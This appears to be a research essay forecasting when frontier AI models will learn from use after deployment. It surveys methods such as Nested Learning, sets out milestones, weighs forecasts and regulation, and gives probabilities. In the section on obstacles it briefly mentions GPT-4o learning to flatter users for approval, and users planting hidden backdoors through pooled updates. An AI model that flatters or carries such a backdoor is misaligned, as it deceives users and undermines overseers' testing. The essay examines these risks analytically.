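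This is the most encouraging of these results for adding facts. The method may help less with skills, since a better way to plan a large program probably can't be stored in a few slots. It also requires a memory layer, which a company would have to build into its next model or add to an existing one with further training. Keeping 89% of an earlier score after one round of updates would not be enough for a product that updated every day.

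### Nested Learning

Monolith updates its embeddings every few minutes and its dense weights once a day. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), from Google, builds different update speeds into a language model's design. It treats a network as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update speed. A standard language model has in effect only two speeds, because the temporary results for the current input change with every token and the weights don't change after training.

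Google's test model, Hope, fills in the range between them. It has a chain of memory blocks, each of which updates its weights at its own fixed interval. One block might update every 500 tokens, the next every 5,000 and another every 50,000. Fast blocks adapt to the current passage, while slow ones keep longer-lasting patterns. If a new passage overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and help restore it. Hope also learns part of its own update rule, whereas ordinary models use a fixed one such as gradient descent.

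Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of Hope with up to 1.3 billion weights. The largest averaged 57.2% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 52.3% for a standard design of the same size. Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates a memory while it reads, averaged 56.8%, so it already had most of Hope's advantage over the standard design.

These tests show that such a model can be good at ordinary language tasks, but not whether it keeps improving over months of work for real users. Hope is also the furthest of these methods from production, because a company can't add it to an existing model with a little extra training. The company would have to build a frontier model around the design, then decide which of the faster blocks to keep separate for each user and which to share.

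## How soon will frontier models learn during deployment?

A leading lab could make its assistant learn from use without building a new model around a design like Hope. It could improve the notes the assistant keeps, train the shared weights on recent conversations more often, or give each business customer an adapter that keeps learning. These steps differ so much in difficulty that one date for all of them would mean little. The table therefore lists four separate milestones that an outsider could check.

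| Milestone | What would count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting memory outside the weights | An assistant saves text in one session and uses it in later ones | Reached |
| 2. Shared weights that learn from use every week | A leading lab trains its main general model on recent use and releases the new weights at least weekly | Reached by Cursor for coding, but not by a leading lab |
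| 3. Customer adapters that keep learning | A leading lab retrains a customer's adapter at least monthly on that customer's own use, as a routine service | Not reached |
| 4. Private weights that change continuously | A flagship general model's weights change during or right after each user's sessions, and the changes last | Not reached |

Only the first milestone involves no change to the model's weights, and ChatGPT had reached it by 2025. Cursor reached a narrower version of the second with Tab and then with Composer's five-hour cycle, which may since have stopped. The third has been partly reached. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers fit LoRA adapters to Gemini models, but each adapter stays fixed until someone starts another training run. Labs keep much of their work secret, so "not reached" means only that no leading lab appears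 to have announced reaching the milestone.

### A slow bottleneck

Patel (2025) makes the best-known case for a long wait, giving even odds in June 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as a human, in any white-collar work, by 2032. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would have to understand a channel's audience and its owner's tastes as well as a human editor would. This test differs from the fourth milestone because a model could pass it by keeping excellent notes without changing any weights, or fail it even if its weights changed after every session.

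Patel spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models and found no way to coach them the way one coaches an employee. The essay compares relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake, writing down what went wrong, and expecting the next student to play well from the notes. No student would learn to play this way, even with better notes. Patel also argued that ideas that look simple in hindsight can take years to work out, citing the two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

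A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028. They accepted that the problem may be hard, but argued that AI will soon speed up research so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within months. In the scenario, a lab adds a fine-tuning run every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work. A clumsy version, which would meet the second milestone, appears in early 2027, and a better one follows by the middle of the year.

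Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to a different step. He argued that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. On this account, AI models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both abilities are measurable and improving. Greenblatt also guessed that labs hadn't built such learning into products because they could get larger gains elsewhere for less effort, which would explain slow progress without any deep obstacle.

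Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) predicted that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years. It also argued that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn were implausible candidates for discovering how to build that ability.

By late 2026 Patel had dropped that last argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The reasons given are that AI had solved famous mathematical problems without learning on the job, and that AI research, like mathematics, offers many goals that a computer can measure. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said that GPT-6 "can't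 be my video editor". Patel's view of what is missing has hardly changed since 2025, but the expected date is now at least two years earlier.

Others still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. AI that capable could presumably invent whatever method it needed to learn during deployment, although neither man's numbers forecast deployment-time learning itself.

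### An overhang

The opposite worry is a "continual learning overhang". Language models hold an enormous amount of knowledge in their weights, and they can pick up a new notation or a house style from a few examples in their input. But they lack a way to move what they learn from their input into their weights. If that is the only missing part, one good method could produce a sudden jump in ability.

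*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel) compares how much information a model stores per token in its weights and in its KV cache. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. While the model reads, its KV cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why a model can use a detail straight after reading it. It also means that a learning method has to discard almost everything in the cache and keep the parts that will matter later, which is harder than copying.

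The June 2026 essay describes two candidate methods. One extends context distillation, which Cursor used for single steps, to a whole session. In the other, which Patel calls dreaming and considers much more speculative, the model builds simulations of a user's work and practises in them. In Patel's sketch of how this might look at the end of 2027, an assistant works beside someone for a week, the person gives a thumbs-up, and the base model absorbs what the assistant learned. That would come close to meeting the second and fourth milestones together.

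There is little published evidence for the overhang, because most experiments in writing experience into weights used small models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making models "forget a little bit less". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful and estimated that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

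### Which forecasts have come due?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, nothing any lab has made public fits that description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, but he gave no date to check that remark against.

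Patel's prediction for 2026 has been little more accurate. No leading lab appears to have released a flagship model that learns by updating its weights and described this as continual learning. Cursor's "real-time RL" came closest in March, and better memory features might also count on a generous reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they haven't released, so Douglas could still prove right about work inside the lab. Being wrong by a year or so is also weak evidence about 2028.

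The least dramatic forecast has held up best. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, predicted that memory files and long inputs would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". In June, the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement using text alone.

### Could notes and frequent releases be enough?

The essay's plan needs no breakthrough. After each task, the assistant writes a few short memories that stay in its input and longer documentation that it can look up. A lab can train this skill by giving the notes to a fresh copy of the model and rewarding notes that help the copy do well. The lab would also test the copy on unrelated tasks, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes, and give smaller rewards for longer notes.

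Suppose a model can read a million tokens and sets aside half for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the lab may have a new version that can compress the old notes and read longer inputs. At 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days. The assistant's general intelligence improves only when a new model arrives, but frontier labs now release one every few months.

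The plan suits facts about a company better than skills that come from practice. The arithmetic also covers only how much text fits, not whether the text captures what matters. Still, if notes deliver most of the benefit, a lab has little reason to take on the difficulties of changing weights for each user.

The essay adds that periodic retraining approaches continual learning as the time between new models shrinks. If that time fell from 50 days to an hour, and each model trained on lessons from the hour before, users would be dealing with a continual learner. The second milestone is a step toward that.

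### Why advertising is an imperfect precedent

Google had a click model learning online by 2013. Most of the obstacles that ad companies overcame are larger for a general assistant, so the history of ad models may be a poor guide to how soon frontier models will learn during deployment.

| Obstacle | For frontier models, compared with ad models |
|---|---|
| Labels | Stronger, especially for one user's private weights |
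| Forgetting | Stronger, though replay makes it manageable in planned updates |
| Feedback loops | Stronger, with more room for deliberate attacks |
| Testing | Much stronger |
| Deletion | Stronger |
| Serving cost | Similar for shared weights, much stronger for private ones |

A click has one clear meaning and usually arrives within moments, whereas a thumbs-up on a week's work arrives once and doesn't show which of a thousand decisions was good. Suppose a new habit would raise the share of weeks that users approve of from 50% to 60%. Detecting this takes 400 ratings with the habit and 400 without, by the sample-size formula used earlier for ad trials. One user giving one rating a week would need about 15 years to supply them, while a million users would need about eight minutes. Written corrections carry far more information than ratings, but the gap between one user and a million is so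 large that shared weights will probably learn from use well before private ones do.

This agrees with Patel's observation that the online learning companies have shipped optimizes one objective across huge numbers of users. Patel adds that some work can't be rehearsed. A lab can run a thousand copies of a coding task, but nobody can replay a court case or an election to find out which decision won it. Distilling a session into the weights doesn't require a score, but it also preserves any wrong belief the model formed during the session. Systems on Continual Learning Bench often formed wrong beliefs early.

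The most confident claim about forgetting comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes Sutton as saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but the *Nature* experiments tested whether that method prevents loss of plasticity, not forgetting, and didn't use a large language model.

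An assistant's feedback loop differs from a recommender's. A recommender chooses what its users see, whereas people bring their own questions to an assistant, so the assistant is less likely to stop getting data on a whole class of requests. But an assistant can learn to flatter users to win their approval, as GPT-4o did. Some users could also deliberately insert a hidden backdoor, and Patel asks in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* how a lab that pools lessons from all its users would prevent this.

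Testing is probably the largest obstacle to weekly updates. A bad frontier model could help someone attack a power grid, which is a more serious harm than the money lost to a bad click model. At Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same concern as the Oxford Martin essay, that learning after release could invalidate earlier safety tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote abstract, extends the concern to alignment training, which also tends to assume a single unchanging base model.

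A lab can release a new version every week even if testing takes three weeks, by testing three versions at once at three times the running cost. Each version would be three weeks old on release, but this matters little for a general model because most text ages slowly. Under the interval formula, staleness alone would rarely justify weekly updates. The reason to make them is to pass on skills that users' work has revealed.

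The milestones differ most clearly in serving cost. Cursor showed that new shared weights are cheap to deploy, but a full private copy of the weights makes economic sense only for a customer with enough traffic to fill a batch. Small private modules attached to shared weights would cost less and would count towards the fourth milestone.

Deletion is harder too, because people tell chatbots things that an ad model never sees.

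The history of ad models is in some respects too pessimistic a guide to language models. A language model can learn as much from one sentence, such as "never edit the generated files", as a click model learns from many clicks. Language models can also help write training data and tests for their successors. But they can follow a page of new instructions without any change to their weights. This is a much better substitute for retraining than giving an ad model fresh inputs, so it makes language models more useful today and weakens the case for updating their weights.

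### What could bring the dates forward?

AI does a growing share of AI research. According to Patel, the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company progresses twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as it did a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led over 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

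If Patel's original date of mid-2032 was right at the old pace, about five and a half years of work remain at that pace. At double speed, the work would take under three years and finish in autumn 2029, or earlier if research sped up further. The estimate is rough because finding a new way to learn isn't obviously a well-scoped task. In response to Patel's argument, Cindy Wu objected that someone first has to define a measure that AI can't game. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would measure learning fairly directly, but faster research can't shorten the months of real use needed to reveal slow failures.

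Automated evaluation would do more than any new learning rule to help developers reach the second milestone. Cursor's fast releases depended on automatic checks. If AI testers could find a frontier model's dangerous weaknesses in a day, the main argument against weekly updates would be much weaker. People would first need good evidence that these testers catch what human experts catch.

Competition pushes in the same direction. Patel predicts that labs will subsidize customers who allow training on their sessions and may withhold the best models from those who refuse. A model that has learned a company's habits would also be hard to leave, since switching would be like replacing an employee with months of experience. In a December 2025 essay, Patel was more doubtful about this advantage, reasoning that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand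 less, and the millionth perhaps almost nothing. Patel also noted that earlier advantages of this kind, such as user engagement, had failed to keep rivals away. If that is right, labs will want usage data but won't need to take large risks to get it a few weeks sooner.

Weekly learning may start with internal use. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model from February 2026, four months before customers got it. Patel treats such gaps as lost learning time and expects pressure to shorten them. But a lab can also learn from its employees during the gap, since they do long, difficult work, can explain what went wrong, and don't bring customers' confidential data into the training set. A lab could therefore update a model weekly from its staff's use for a year before the public heard of it.

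### What could hold them back?

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Labs in this position are unlikely to let unreviewed conversations change a flagship model's weights. They might restrict models that learn during deployment to internal use, although Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

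The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a modest obstacle to learning during deployment, because auditors need something stable to examine. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these commitments forbids frequent updates, and auditors could examine either a finished model or a written procedure for changing one. If the January standards accept procedures, companies could update their models weekly and still comply.

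Congress could do much more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If every update counted as a release, a weekly learner would need 52 approvals a year. The regulator could avoid this by approving an updating plan in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.
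- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which suits a changing model better than a single check before release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably slow weekly updates least.

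Patel thinks it would be a mistake to settle on any such system now, because the line between training and deployment may soon disappear. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. If a lab released a new version every week, about 13 versions would reach users between quarterly inspections. Quarterly inspections would be reasonable if each version differed little from the last and the lab ran its own tests in between, but they would be a poor safeguard against a model that acquired a dangerous skill in the second week of the quarter.

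### How likely is each milestone?

The probabilities below are judgements, not the output of a formal model. A milestone counts only if the lab or reliable reporting confirms it publicly.

| Milestone | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights of a leading lab's main model learn from use at least weekly | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Customer adapters learn routinely from use | 30% | 50% | 75% |
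| A flagship's weights change continuously for each user | 3% | 10% | 30% |

The first row assumes roughly a one-in-five chance each year. Cursor has shown that the machinery works for a model with a trillion weights, which is a reason not to set the figure lower. But no leading lab has publicly followed it, and the labs' safety worries are growing. The figure for 2027 should at least double if a lab published several months of results from weekly updates, with comparisons against a frozen version, or if automated tests matched human experts at finding dangerous weaknesses. A law that treated each update as a new release should cut the figures for 2027 and 2028 by more than half.

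Frontier models have an estimated chance of about 30% each year of starting to learn during deployment through adapters. The serving software already exists, each customer's data stays out of other customers' weights, and a business can judge the results on its own work. However, adapters stop working whenever the base model changes, while notes carry over to the new model. The most useful evidence would be a fair comparison of adapters and notes on the same months of work, using a current frontier model. A clear win for adapters would raise the estimate, but a tie would lower it a lot because notes are easier to inspect and delete.

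The last row starts low because a lab would have to train a model on one person's sparse feedback, serve private weights cheaply and find a way to test millions of versions. The yearly chance rises over time because AI-led research could plausibly solve the first two problems by 2030. Patel's scenario for late 2027 would require all of this within about a year, so the estimate is only 3%. The best reason to raise these numbers would be a model with hundreds of billions of weights that kept improving for one user over several months without losing its other skills or its refusals. If newer models get most of the possible improvement from text alone, labs may never have enough reason to build the feature, even if they know how.
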